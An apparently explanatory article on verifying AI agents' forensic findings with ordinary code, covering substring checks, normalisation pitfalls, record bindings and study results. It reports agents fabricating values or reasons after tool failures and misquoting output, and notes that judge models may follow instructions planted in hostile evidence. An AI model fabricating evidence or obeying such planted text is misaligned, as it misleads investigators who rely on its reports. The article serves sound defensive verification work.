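# Checking AI-generated findings with ordinary code: verbatim quotation checks, corrective retries and escalation

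## What a finding is and what ordinary code can check about it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that runs tools for it, such as a database search or a program that lists the processes in a copy of a computer's memory. The agent reads what each tool returns, picks the next tool, and eventually reports what it has found. A *finding* is one statement in that report, together with the evidence the agent cites for it. Of the many errors an agent can make in a finding, one of the simplest is citing a number that no tool returned. The software can keep a copy of everything the tools returned, and a few lines of ordinary code can search that copy for the number, so catching this error doesn't require an expert or a second model. The search can't catch some other errors, and which ones it misses depends mostly on where the error was introduced.

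### From the tool call to the finding

The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The tool runs and returns text or data. The surrounding software, which developers call the harness, stores this *raw tool output* before the model summarises it. Most raw output consists of *records*, which are units that code can address one at a time, such as a table row, a log line or a field of a response. The model then reads the output and writes the finding. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

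*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool hallucination as a call to an unregistered tool, or to a real tool with arguments that are not in its schema (the declared list of arguments it accepts). *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls among about 120,800 actions by coding agents, or roughly 8%. Four in five of the sampled runs had failed at their task, so the share in successful runs may well be lower. These errors were at least visible, since the harness rejected about half of the calls and the rest failed on execution.

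A valid but wrong argument is much harder to notice. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared pairs of runs of the same tasks on simulated tools. In one run of each pair, one argument of the first call was swapped for another valid one, such as Manchester for London. Over 1,085 pairs, the swap raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 286 answers that turned from right to wrong, 157 came from agents that never repeated the call with the correct argument. The raw output in such a run is genuine, and the answer may match it exactly, even though both concern the wrong city.

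Gurram's agents reported a result without using the tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Most of these cases occurred because the harness accepted an action and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run before carrying out the action. The models are also older, so the rates apply to that setup and not to agents in general.

At the next step the tool runs and returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, fed such responses to gemini-2.5-flash. When the response carried an error status, the model reported the failure honestly every time under their main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value itself was redacted, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value it did not have or made up a reason for withholding one. Across all types of failure the rate was 14.1%. One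 extra sentence in the prompt, which told the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, brought it down to 0.87%, and code can read that declaration with a simple text pattern. (An LLM did the labelling here. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on a sample of 30.)

Even when a tool's output is correct, the model can misreport it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into four classes: the answer contradicts a value in the output, adds content the output does not support, leaves out something the question required, or refers to an action that no available tool can perform. In *find-evil*, the developer vinayvobbili gives examples from digital forensics. An agent that reads through a 50,000-line dump itself may report a .ru domain as .com, or call powershell.exe, an ordinary Windows program, "the malware".

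In the final step, the agent turns its reading into a claim. It can copy every value correctly, cite the right record, and still draw a conclusion that the record does not support. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious fault, in which the answer is true but the evidence supplied does not establish it. They class such an answer as a correct guess and do not credit it as a supported finding, because an investigator cannot check it from that evidence.

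### Code checks and LLM judges

A *check* is a rule in ordinary code that takes a finding and the stored output and always returns the same verdict for the same input. Developers also call it a critic, validator, gate or verifier. A check can be very small. For example, one of the ready-made checks in Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators* passes a text if it contains a given string, with a setting for case sensitivity. The usual alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output.

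A judge can give different verdicts on the same item even when its temperature, the control for randomness in its output, is set to zero, as developers commonly do to get stable verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges at temperature zero, ten times each on identical items, and measured flip rates between 0.13% and 9.7% depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 2.8% and 7.9% for two GPT models at the same setting. Judges may flip less often on findings, because the judges in Ayyagari's study were choosing between two answers, which is a looser question than whether a row contains the number 1332. Ayyagari also found that the flips largely cancelled out in the overall rankings, but the verdict on a single finding is not averaged with others.

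A judge needs at least one model call per verdict, while Gurram's rule-based monitor called no model and took about 7 microseconds per run. A developer can therefore run such rules on every finding, and again after every correction. But simple rules can be inaccurate. On the tasks that Gurram could verify, the monitor withheld 186 of one model's answers. In a parallel run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, whereas withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of that gap is noise between the two runs, but one of the rules withheld any answer with a number that appeared in no tool output, and its number pattern also matched list numbering and parts of dates. A correct finding that fails a check in this way is a *false rejection*.

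Persuasion matters most when somebody hostile wrote part of the evidence. The memory of a hacked computer contains text that the intruder put there, and a model judging the findings may follow instructions in that text, while a string comparison only checks whether characters match. The documentation of *witness*, an open-source forensic tool released in 2026 by the same developer as *find-evil*, states more generally that a second model "can be talked out of a correct refutation", but gives no measurement. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), cited by Ayyagari, provide some indirect support. They found that LLM safety evaluators changed their verdicts when a text's superficial features changed but its substance did not. Hostile text can still exploit a bug in code. The developer of *witness* found, while attacking his own tool, that a line break in a file path could forge a section of findings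 in the final report. He fixed the bug, and such a fix holds for every later input of the same shape.

Model judges are clearly better than code at assessing meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based grading as brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern, and model-based grading as flexible enough for open-ended work. No string comparison can determine whether eight log lines together show that a password was stolen. Code can check only the meaning that someone has already written into a rule, and if the rule is bad, the code will apply it every time.

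In an example from Gurram, an earlier scoring rule, also ordinary code, passed an answer if it shared a few words with a stored reference text. It rated Gemini-2.0-Flash correct on 63.4% of 306 runs. A stricter program, which compared the tools called, the arguments and the reported values with what the tools return, put the figure at 5.6%, because the model had hardly run any tools. Most of what the first rule passed was therefore *false acceptance*, meaning wrong findings that pass. LLM judges also did badly on data from this study, but they could not have done well, because they were given only the reference texts, which described the tasks and left out the answers.

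Strands Agents recommends running code checks first and using LLM evaluators for more nuanced assessment. This division makes sense as long as the code checks aren't treated as the whole evaluation.

### Why forensics, and what Find Evil! measured

The problem is unusually clear in digital forensics, the examination of computers for traces of an intrusion. A process number is often four digits, and a network address is four small numbers with dots between them. A language model can write a plausible value as easily as a real one, and a reader cannot tell them apart by looking. Mistaking one for the other is serious because responders isolate machines and block addresses based on these values. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, calls fabricated evidence in this field "potentially career-ending and legally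 catastrophic". US courts that apply the Daubert test for expert evidence ask, among other things, whether a method can be tested and has a known error rate. Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that both questions are harder to answer when an agent picks its own steps for each query.

Forensics is also convenient for checking. Its tools print tables of exact values, and either 1332 is in the row or it isn't.

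Lee's system, Protocol SIFT, connects an agent to more than 200 forensic tools. He concedes that forcing the agent to work through these tools makes it invent less but doesn't stop it entirely, and he tells analysts to compare the agent's summary with the raw output. Protocol SIFT was the starting point for a public competition held from 15 April to 15 June 2026, which SANS Institute's *Find Evil!* announced as the first hackathon for autonomous incident response. According to SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, every submission had to trace each finding to a specific artifact, file, offset or log entry. The judges first ran the submissions on case data, then tried to make the agents tamper with evidence, and finally reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen.

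*SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (SANS Institute, 2026), which announced the results on 27 August, reports 4,413 registered entrants, 291 teams with working code and 123 qualifying entries. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations of the qualifying entries. The release also states that fabrication was "effectively ruled out", so judges could compare entries on thoroughness. It doesn't give the number of fabricated findings per report or a figure for agents without the safeguards. The passage's closest thing to a figure is that almost every entry blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation, which doesn't measure fabrication.

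The winning entry, *mulder*, shows why the phrase needs care. It rejects any finding that cites a nonexistent tool call. Its developer, Caleb Evans, publishes scorecards for a practice case with an answer key from NIST, the US standards institute. Over three runs per model, the median share of false positives (claims that the key contradicts) was 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% with each of two open-weight models. Those claims may not be invented, since an agent can cite a real tool call and be wrong about what it showed.

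### Three findings to follow

The records shipped with *witness* make a small worked example. They are real output from Volatility 3, a program that analyses copies of a computer's memory. The copies came from two Windows machines in a SANS training case, one compromised and one clean.

On the compromised machine, the process list contains rundll32.exe, process number 3720. Its parent, the process that started it, is powershell.exe, number 1332. On the clean machine, the list of network connections shows svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, connected to 172.16.4.10 on port 8080. The three findings below are all wrong. The tool's developer scripted them as test claims, modelled on mistakes that agents make.

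| Finding | What it reports | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| A | The parent of rundll32.exe (3720) is process 1233 | The parent is process 1332 |
| B | The compromised machine connected to an outside server at 185.220.101.5 | No record with that address |
| C | svchost.exe contacted an external command server at 172.16.4.10:8080 | A connection from svchost.exe to 172.16.4.10:8080 |

An intruder uses a command server to send orders to the computers he controls, so C is a serious accusation. Every value in C is accurate. Searching the raw output for a quoted string is enough to check B, but checking A requires a link to one particular record, and checking C requires a test of the conclusion itself.

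### Where a finding can go next

Ordinary code can also decide what happens after a check. If a finding passes, the software accepts it into the report. If it fails in a way the agent could fix, the software returns it with a *corrective instruction*, a message stating what failed and what the agent may do next, and the agent makes a *retry*. *mulder* does something similar between the phases of an investigation. A failed gate triggers a limited number of retries, and when a single agent resumes work, its instructions list the gaps it has to fill.

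The agent sometimes returns the same failed finding, perhaps in new words. Code can detect such a *repeat*, using a stated rule for what counts as the same, and stop the loop. The remaining option is *escalation*, where automatic attempts end and a person takes over the case. Escalation suits failures that the agent cannot repair and cases where a retry could do harm, for instance by repeating an action that should happen only once.

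## Matching a quotation to the raw tool output

The easiest property of a finding for code to test is whether the text it quotes occurs in the output it cites. A system that requires this of every quotation has *verbatim grounding*. The developer has to decide what counts as the same text, and that decision determines which errors the check misses.

### The substring rule

The check compares a quotation *q* with the stored output *T* that the finding cites. It first *normalises* both texts with a function *N*, which makes the same fixed changes to each, such as turning every run of spaces and line breaks into one space. The quotation passes if *N(q)* is a substring of *N(T)*, meaning that it appears there as one unbroken sequence of characters.

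```
check_quote(q, T):
    q = N(q)
    T = N(T)
    if length(q) < minimum:   return TOO SHORT
    if q occurs in T:         return PASS
    return NOT FOUND
```

The check needs a minimum quotation length because the empty string is a substring of every text, so an agent could otherwise pass by quoting nothing.

Finding B reports that the compromised machine connected to 185.220.101.5. Here *q* is the address and *T* is the stored list of that machine's network connections. The address has no spaces, letters or quotation marks, so *N* doesn't change it. It is 13 characters long, which is enough if the minimum is, say, eight. The search finds no match in the list, so the finding fails. The agent should not report the connection based on the output it cited, though the machine may still have contacted that server.

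Airbnb applies the same rule to an agent that helps its customer-support staff. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) includes the complete validator. The agent reads a support case, searches internal articles, and writes guidance with up to 15 snippets copied from those articles. When the agent tries to save the file, a script changes curly quotation marks and apostrophes to straight ones, collapses whitespace, and looks for each snippet only in the article it cites. The match is case-sensitive, and each snippet must have at least 15 characters. If any snippet fails, the script rejects the whole file.

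Airbnb's agent puts each snippet in its own field, so the script has the exact text to search for. When a quotation is in running prose, code first has to find where it starts and ends. *N* is the harder part to get right, though.

### What counts as the same text

Without any normalisation, accurate quotations fail the check over differences that no reader would care about. But every difference the code ignores also lets some inaccurate quotations pass.

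| Normalisation | A right quotation that fails without it | A wrong quotation that can pass with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode form NFKC, which merges variants of a character | "é" stored as one character but quoted as "e" plus an accent | "102" against "10²", because NFKC turns the superscript into an ordinary 2 |
| Curly quotation marks become straight | A name with a curly apostrophe, quoted with a straight one | The name of one file against a record of another, where only the apostrophe differs |
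| Runs of whitespace become one space | A sentence that the tool wrapped over two lines | A string that joins the end of one table row to the start of the next |
| Letter case ignored | Sysmon64.exe against sysmon64.exe | A Base64 string with one letter in the wrong case, which decodes to different bytes |
| An ellipsis may stand for omitted text | "3720 … rundll32.exe", with the parent's number left out | "The scan found … malware" against "The scan found no malware" |
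| A longer value may match one that the tool cut off | subject_srv.exe against subject_srv.ex | Any other name that begins with the same 14 characters |

Most of these false acceptances would be rare accidents in ordinary documents. They matter more in forensics, where the intruder may have chosen the file names and command lines.

As a compromise, *witness* accepts a value that differs only in letter case and adds a note to the finding. The rationale is that both spellings mean the same object on Windows. On Linux they could be two different files, so whether this tolerance is appropriate depends on the system under examination. The tool also strips spaces around a value. It rejects nearly every other difference, including a zero-width space and a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. An agent that retypes a lookalike domain in plain Latin letters therefore correctly fails the check,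 because the two domains are different.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, writes out lawyers' long-standing conventions for altered quotations as instructions. An ellipsis may only replace intervening text, so every visible part of the quotation must still appear in the source. If brackets mark a changed capital, as in "[W]here", the checker leaves that word out of the search. A program can handle an ellipsis by splitting the quotation there and searching for the pieces in order, but these rules can't detect an omission that changes the meaning, such as a dropped "no". Rows of tool output are usually short enough to quote whole, so a forensic checker can reasonably refuse ellipses.

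The truncated name in the table is a real case. Volatility prints at most 14 bytes of a process name, because that is all the Windows kernel structure holds. An agent that recognises the program will naturally write the full subject_srv.exe. *witness* rejects this, explaining that the longer name is an inference, and the agent can then resubmit the name as printed. The agent was probably right, so this is a false rejection, but the correction takes one retry and the report then quotes what the tool returned.

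Forensic analysts often write IP addresses in the form 185[.]220[.]101[.]5 so that nobody opens them by accident. Either *N* has to remove the brackets or the agent has to quote the raw form.

A correct quotation can also fail because the code searches the wrong text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) tested 5,427,588 quotations about plant and animal species against a database column and found 90.12% of them there. Excluding one type of quotation raised the rate to 93.49%. That type accounts for more than a third of the failures, which the paper attributes to the quoted text never being written to that column. Similarly, if a forensic harness stored only the first thousand lines of a long output, correct quotations from later lines would fail.

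So far both sides of the comparison have been text. Checkers that compare typed values, such as numbers, have further ways to go wrong, and the developer of *witness* reports three from his own code:

- **Full-width digits.** Unicode contains a wide version of each digit for East Asian typesetting. The program recognised numbers with a pattern that accepts every decimal digit in Unicode, so "３７２０" compared equal to process 3720.
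- **The number 1 and True.** The programming language Python treats the truth value True as equal to 1. A finding that claimed the value 1 could therefore match a field that only records yes or no.
- **Leading zeros.** The program read 007 as the number 7. By the same logic, account 00417 would match a claim about account 417, which may belong to somebody else.

He fixed all three problems, but applying NFKC to everything would bring back the first, because NFKC also converts full-width digits to ordinary ones. That would be right for a Japanese invoice, but in a copy of a hacked computer's memory it's safer to keep the characters distinct and to compare identifiers as text, even when they consist of digits.

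### Why short strings prove little

Finding A gives the parent of rundll32.exe as process 1233, but the record has 1332. If the agent quotes just "1233" and the code searches the whole stored output, it could easily find those digits elsewhere, such as in a timestamp or a memory address.

The chance is easy to estimate if the digits are random. A text of *n* digits has *n − k + 1* places where a number of *k* digits could start, and each place matches with probability 1 in 10<sup>k</sup>. The expected number of matches is

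*m* = (*n − k* + 1) / 10<sup>k</sup>

and the probability of at least one is approximately 1 − e<sup>−m</sup>. With 20,000 digits and a four-digit number, *m* is 19,997 / 10,000, or almost exactly 2, and the probability is about 86%. So a four-digit number that the agent made up will usually pass.

Each further digit makes *m* ten times smaller. The probability falls to 18% for five digits, 2% for six, and 0.02% for eight.

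Real output isn't random, so the figures can be too high or too low. The year appears in almost every row of a log, while some numbers can't appear at all. But the estimate is good enough to show that a match on four digits is weak evidence and that searching less text helps. The process list from the compromised machine has 57 rows. If each row holds about 50 digits, searching only that list reduces the chance of an accidental match from 86% to roughly 25%.

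A wrong value can also match part of a correct one. The address 172.16.4.1 is a substring of 172.16.4.10, which is a different machine. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, warns that "not admitted" contains "admitted". For numbers and addresses, the code can require that no letter or digit comes immediately before or after the match. This rejects the wrong address but doesn't detect the missing "not", and it only partly helps with chance matches. If the 20,000 random digits come as 5,000 separate four-digit numbers, the probability that at least one of them is 1233 is still about 39%.

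Asking for longer quotations is more effective, but Airbnb's minimum of 15 characters wouldn't transfer well to forensics, because it would reject 185.220.101.5 as too short even if the address were in the record. The system of Handschuh and colleagues avoids this by separating the quotation from the value. One test checks whether the quotation occurs in the source, and another checks whether the value occurs in the quotation. For finding A, the agent would have to quote the whole row for process 3720. If it copies the row correctly, the parent number in it is not 1233. If it changes the row to fit, the row no longer matches the output. The wrong number could still pass if it appeared elsewhere in the same row, for example in a timestamp. Preventing that requires tying the value to one named field.

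### How often models misquote

How often a quotation matches the raw tool output varies greatly with the model, and also with the matching rule. The most useful measurements for a developer are of first attempts, before any checker has asked the model to retry.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use clinical guidelines to answer 222 synthetic medical questions and support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. Code then searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring differences in case and minor symbols and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. All of claude-opus-5's quotations passed, as did 98.9% of claude-sonnet-5's. For the smaller claude-haiku-4.5, 69.0% passed, even though these allowances helped it more than any other model.

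*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and somewhat older models. Six models answered 67 veterinary questions from research articles and produced more than 12,000 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. The first column of figures gives the share of excerpts that code found verbatim on the cited lines.

| Model | Exact match | With ellipses allowed | Also counting formatting differences and faithful paraphrases |
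|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 87.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 45.6% | 85.5% |

GPT-5.4 gained 12 points from the ellipsis rule alone because it often shortens its quotations. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped slightly, which suggests that the two tests differed in some other way, since a looser rule should never match fewer excerpts.

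For the last column, an LLM sorted the excerpts that had failed to match, and it agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 samples. If its sorting is roughly right, five of the six models rarely fabricated excerpts, and most failures of the exact test were paraphrases or changes of format. The sixth model, Mistral Small 4, fabricated about 14% of its excerpts. The exact test is right to reject paraphrases, since a paraphrase inside quotation marks is a misquotation. But a developer who treats every failed match as a fabrication will badly overestimate how much the model fabricates.

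The figures from Airbnb look better than almost all of these. Across 132 cases, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, delivered 1,769 snippets. Of these, 99.7% matched the article byte for byte, and the rest, about five snippets, differed only in a curly or straight apostrophe, so all of them passed after normalisation. But the validator accepts a file only when all its snippets pass, so this result was almost guaranteed. Bako and colleagues state that they did not log rejections or retries, so the error rate on the first attempt is unknown and could be noticeably higher than 0.3%. With 13 snippets per file, an error rate of 1% per snippet would make about one file in eight fail at the first attempt, and the final figures would look the same after a successful retry.

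In a pilot by Handschuh and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss:20b reviewed 20 changes to sets of rules, three times each, and reported decisions that contradicted the stated reason for the change. All 34 of its remarks quoted the reason verbatim, so the quotation check rejected none of them. The texts were short, which left little room for error. Even if the remarks were independent, 34 successes would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, and repeated reviews of the same change are not independent.

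The check can lower a weak model's score. Handschuh and colleagues also tried a strict quotation rule on an open model with 8 billion parameters that was extracting facts from documents. The model scored 45% with the rule and 60% without it, because the rule rejected correct values that the model had failed to quote exactly. They conclude that the acceptance rule must fit the model's ability to quote.

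The required answer format may also affect how accurately a model copies text. In a very small test, *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports that a model copied the same content exactly in 9 of 9 attempts when it wrote the text between marker lines, and in 0 of 9 when it used a quoted string or JSON, a common data format. JSON requires a backslash before every quotation mark inside a string, which is one more thing the model can get wrong. The effect can't be general, since Airbnb's agent also delivers its snippets in JSON. But it is easy to test for, and a checker should in any case decode the JSON before comparing anything.

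### Fuzzy matching

Faced with so many harmless mismatches, a developer may prefer to accept a quotation that is merely close. Fuzzy matching computes a similarity score and passes anything above a threshold. The basic ratio in RapidFuzz, a widely used library, is

score = 100 × (1 − *d/L*)

where *d* is the number of single characters one has to delete or insert to turn one string into the other, and *L* is the combined length of the two strings.

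A similarity score is a poor test for findings that depend on exact values. Between "1233" and "1332", *d* is 2 and *L* is 8, so the score is 75. If the agent quotes more of the row, "3720 1233 rundll32.exe", the score against the true row rises to 95, because *d* is still 2 but *L* is now 44. A longer quotation is less likely to pass an exact match by accident, but it reduces the effect of one wrong number on a similarity score.

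The error rate a study reports also depends on the threshold it chooses. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) checked evidence that an LLM had extracted from research papers and labelled everything below the threshold a hallucination. Excluding evidence about tables and figures, the hallucination rate for the same model output was 0.63% at a threshold of 70 and 1.44% at 80.

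Fuzzy matching made sense in that study because the source text came from a program that reads PDF files, and such programs make mistakes that an exact test would have counted as the model's. Forensic tools print text directly, so this reason mostly doesn't apply to their output.

Some systems give fuzzy matching a smaller role. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), on extracting data from business documents, tries an exact match first and gives it the highest confidence, then falls back on a similarity score where the formatting differs. SCILIRE, a system for building scientific datasets described in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), shows the strength of the match as a graded signal to a human expert, who decides. A forensic checker could also use a similarity score to find the row the agent probably meant and show it in the error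 message, while still rejecting the finding.

### Letting the model point and the code copy

All of these problems arise because the model retypes text that the software already has. The model can instead return only a pointer to the text, such as a record number or field name, and code can insert the text itself.

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this with SymGen, which they describe in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. The model receives structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and writes a summary with field names in double curly brackets where the values should go. A parser then replaces each name with the value from the data. If a field doesn't exist, the parser prints "undefined", so the error is visible. In their tests on fictional biographies and basketball summaries, this happened in at most 4% of the outputs.

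They also tried the opposite order, having a program search a summary for each value in the data and link every occurrence to that value's field. This is close to what a substring check does. On 20 games, human annotators judged more than 99.5% of the model's own references correct, but only 35% or 46% of the links made by searching, depending on which model had written the summary. The search did badly because many fields in a basketball table hold the same small numbers, and a program can't tell from the string "12" alone whether it means one player's points or another's rebounds. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, but a better model wouldn't remove this ambiguity because it comes from the data.

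Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a more recent version, for summarising the logs of industrial work shifts. The developers checked every field of the summary and found that more than half had values that already existed in the log. Code now copies those fields, such as the time, description and severity, from the source. The model returns identifiers of log entries and judgements about them, such as which section an entry belongs in. If it also returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the source's value and records the attempted change. The copied fields matched the source in every test, as they must in this design. All the logs were synthetic, so it's less clear how good the model's judgements would be on real ones.

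Pointers can also work for prose. In one of the patterns described by Handschuh and colleagues, the software numbers the passages of a source and the model answers with passage numbers. For a value such as a fee, the model writes the words before and after a gap without seeing the amount, and code fills the gap. The code rejects any wording that contains a digit, so the model can't add a number of its own. Handschuh and colleagues have not measured this pattern themselves, but they cite a hackathon entry that used a weaker form of it for civil-protection alerts, where the model still saw the facts. The official hazard term and all the facts appeared verbatim in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same small model translated freely.

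This would work better in the forensic example. To report the parent of rundll32.exe, the agent would name the record for process 3720 and its parent field, and the code would print 1332, so the agent could not transpose the digits. Finding B could not get into the report either, because there is no record for the agent to name. The harness needs to split the output into records first, which is easy for a table and harder for free text.

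The model can still choose the wrong record. If an agent points to the row above the right one, it will get an exact copy of a value that belongs to another process. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models identified the relevant document reliably but struggled to pick out the exact passage in it. Two methods that forced models to cite exact passages helped them identify evidence, but the selected passages then fitted the claims less closely.

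## Tying a quotation to the right record

According to Finding A, process 1233 is the parent of rundll32.exe. This claim is about one cell in one row of the process list, but a search for the digits 1233 only tests whether they appear somewhere. To test the claim itself, code needs a *binding*, an explicit link from the finding to one record and, where possible, to one field and its value.

### Three claims and how to check them

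A value in a finding can match the evidence in three ways, each stricter than the one before:

1. The string occurs somewhere in the stored output.
2. The string occurs in the record that the finding cites.
3. The cited field of that record holds the value.

A substring search over the stored output tests only the first claim, so Finding A passes if 1233 happens to appear elsewhere. A real number from the wrong row is worse, because it always passes. For example, the parent of powershell.exe (1332) is another powershell.exe, number 3920. If the agent gave 3920 as the parent of rundll32.exe, the search would pass because 3920 is in the list.

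Searching only the cited record tests the second claim. It would probably catch 3920, but it can miss an error when one row holds several numbers of the same kind. The row for rundll32.exe contains both 3720 and 1332, so a finding that wrongly gave 1332 as the process's own number would pass.

The Find Evil! winner, *mulder*, instead checks that the tool calls cited in a finding exist. Each finding must list the identifiers of the calls it rests on, and the server looks them up in its log and rejects findings that cite nonexistent calls. This establishes only that the source is real, which isn't enough to support even the first claim. Finding A passes because the tool that lists processes did run.

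Call identifiers are still useful to a human reviewer. SANS counts 773 logged tool executions in one run of *mulder* on 120 GB of evidence. The reviewer can use a citation to see which of them to open, but then has to find the right row.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a broader check, in which the software running the agent issues a signed receipt for each tool call, so an invented call has no receipt. The software also extracts selected facts from the tool's output, such as counts, names and dates, and compares the model's claims with them. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, the claim fails the check. The comparison covers only the facts that a developer has chosen to extract for that tool.

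The comparison in *witness* tests the third claim directly. The agent submits each binding as a record, a field and a value, and code reads the record again:

```
check_binding(record_id, field, value):
    r = store[record_id]
    if r does not exist:         return NO SUCH RECORD
    if r has no such field:      return NO SUCH FIELD
    if r[field] differs from value:   return WRONG VALUE
    return PASS
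```

The tool also checks that the log contains the call that produced the record. If any check fails, the tool returns an error and rejects the finding, with no option to override.

| Check | Question it answers | Result for finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Substring search | Does 1233 occur in the stored output? | Passes if the digits occur elsewhere |
| Call identifier (*mulder*) | Did the cited tool call take place? | Passes |
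| Record, field and value (*witness*) | Does the parent field in the record for process 3720 hold 1233? | Fails, because the field holds 1332 |

Only the last check is sure to reject finding A, and only if the agent binds the value it states. A field comparison doesn't check the accompanying sentence, so an agent could bind the parent field to 1332 and still write 1233 in its prose. This is another reason to have code copy the value into the report. *witness* rereads each value from the store when printing it, and doesn't issue the report if a record has changed since the tool accepted the finding.

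### What a binding depends on

Finding A needs two bindings, one for the process number and one for the parent. Both must point to the same record, or an agent could take the process number from one row and the parent from another. In *witness*, a finding must declare its subject, such as process 3720, and the bindings must prove that value. The tool also rejects a finding whose bindings come from two different machines, which matters because two Windows computers can easily have processes with the same number.

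The agent also needs the exact field names. If it guesses, it may choose a plausible name, such as "threat_level" or "malicious", and waste a turn on a rejected finding. *witness* therefore provides a list of the fields that occur in its records, with sample values and the share of records that have each one. The list can't serve as evidence, because the code still looks for the field in the cited record.

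Many tools return nested data instead of tables. *witness* names every value in a nested response by its path, so a finding can cite a count three levels down in the same way as a process number. It also keeps empty lists as values, because a finding about missing tags can only rest on a response that lists no tags, not on a query that was never run.

These checks rely on the parser, the code that turns a tool's output into records. If a parser splits a table at the wrong character, it can produce plausible records with values under the wrong field names, and the comparison will then confirm false findings. *witness* therefore requires the user to declare the file format instead of inferring it. It also rejects a table with two columns of the same name, because a binding to that name would be ambiguous.

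The developer tested *witness* on 1,083 scripted claims about the two machines. It accepted all 519 that the evidence supports and rejected the other 564. Those figures cover tests of conclusions as well as bindings. They are good evidence that the code does what he intended, but the claims repeat 29 patterns of error that he chose himself across many records. They don't show how it would do on an agent's own mistakes, or on a third machine.

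OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) links model output to records in a similar way. It is an example program that reviews warnings about possible flaws in source code. Each warning gets an identifier, and the model that makes the final assessment returns the identifier with its judgement. Code then maps the identifier back to the file, line, file hash and scanner rule. The program stops if an identifier is unknown, appears twice or is missing. The test for missing identifiers catches records that the agent never dealt with, which a binding check alone can't do.

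### When nobody can resolve the citation

An identifier is useful only if someone can tell which record it refers to. Yun and colleagues tested what happens when that information is gone. They used saved runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the documents they read. In its banking tasks, agents read bills and make simulated transfers. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the identifiers of the inputs it was relying on.

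In the study's worked example, an agent reads a bill and then sends money to the recipient named in it. The agent cites the input "in-3" for the transfer, and a separate table shows that in-3 is the result of reading the bill. Without that table, the log would still contain the bill, the transfer and the citation, but a reader couldn't tell what in-3 referred to.

Yun and colleagues define two sets for a value *s* that the agent used in an action *a*. The first contains every earlier record in which the value occurs:

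*H(s, a)* = the addresses of all external records before *a* that contain *s*

External records are things like tool results, as opposed to the user's own request. The matching is literal and case-sensitive. The second set keeps only those records that the agent also cited:

*J(s, a)* = *H(s, a)* ∩ { *m(b)* : *b* is an identifier the agent cited for *a* }

The table *m* translates an identifier into the address of a record, and ∩ means that an address has to be in both sets. In the example, *H* contains only the result of reading the bill. The bank's confirmation repeats the recipient, but it comes from the transfer, so it isn't earlier evidence. With the table, *m*(in-3) points to the result of reading the bill, so *J* contains that result too. Without the table, *H* is unchanged, but *J* can't be computed.

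The researchers picked 96 runs by a fixed rule, and 64 of them had a suitable action and value. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read the logs and reported which records the agent had cited as the source of the value. In 36 of the 64 cases, the answer was clear without the table, either because the agent had cited nothing or because no earlier record contained the value. In the other 28, the only justified answer without the table was that the evidence was insufficient.

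| Answers in the 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, no table | Luna, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified refusal to decide | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct and supported | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported claim that was nevertheless true | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those claims were true. It could find the value, since it identified *H* correctly in all 64 cases. The unsupported claims seem to rest on the assumption that the agent cited the record where the value appeared, which is reasonable and usually correct.

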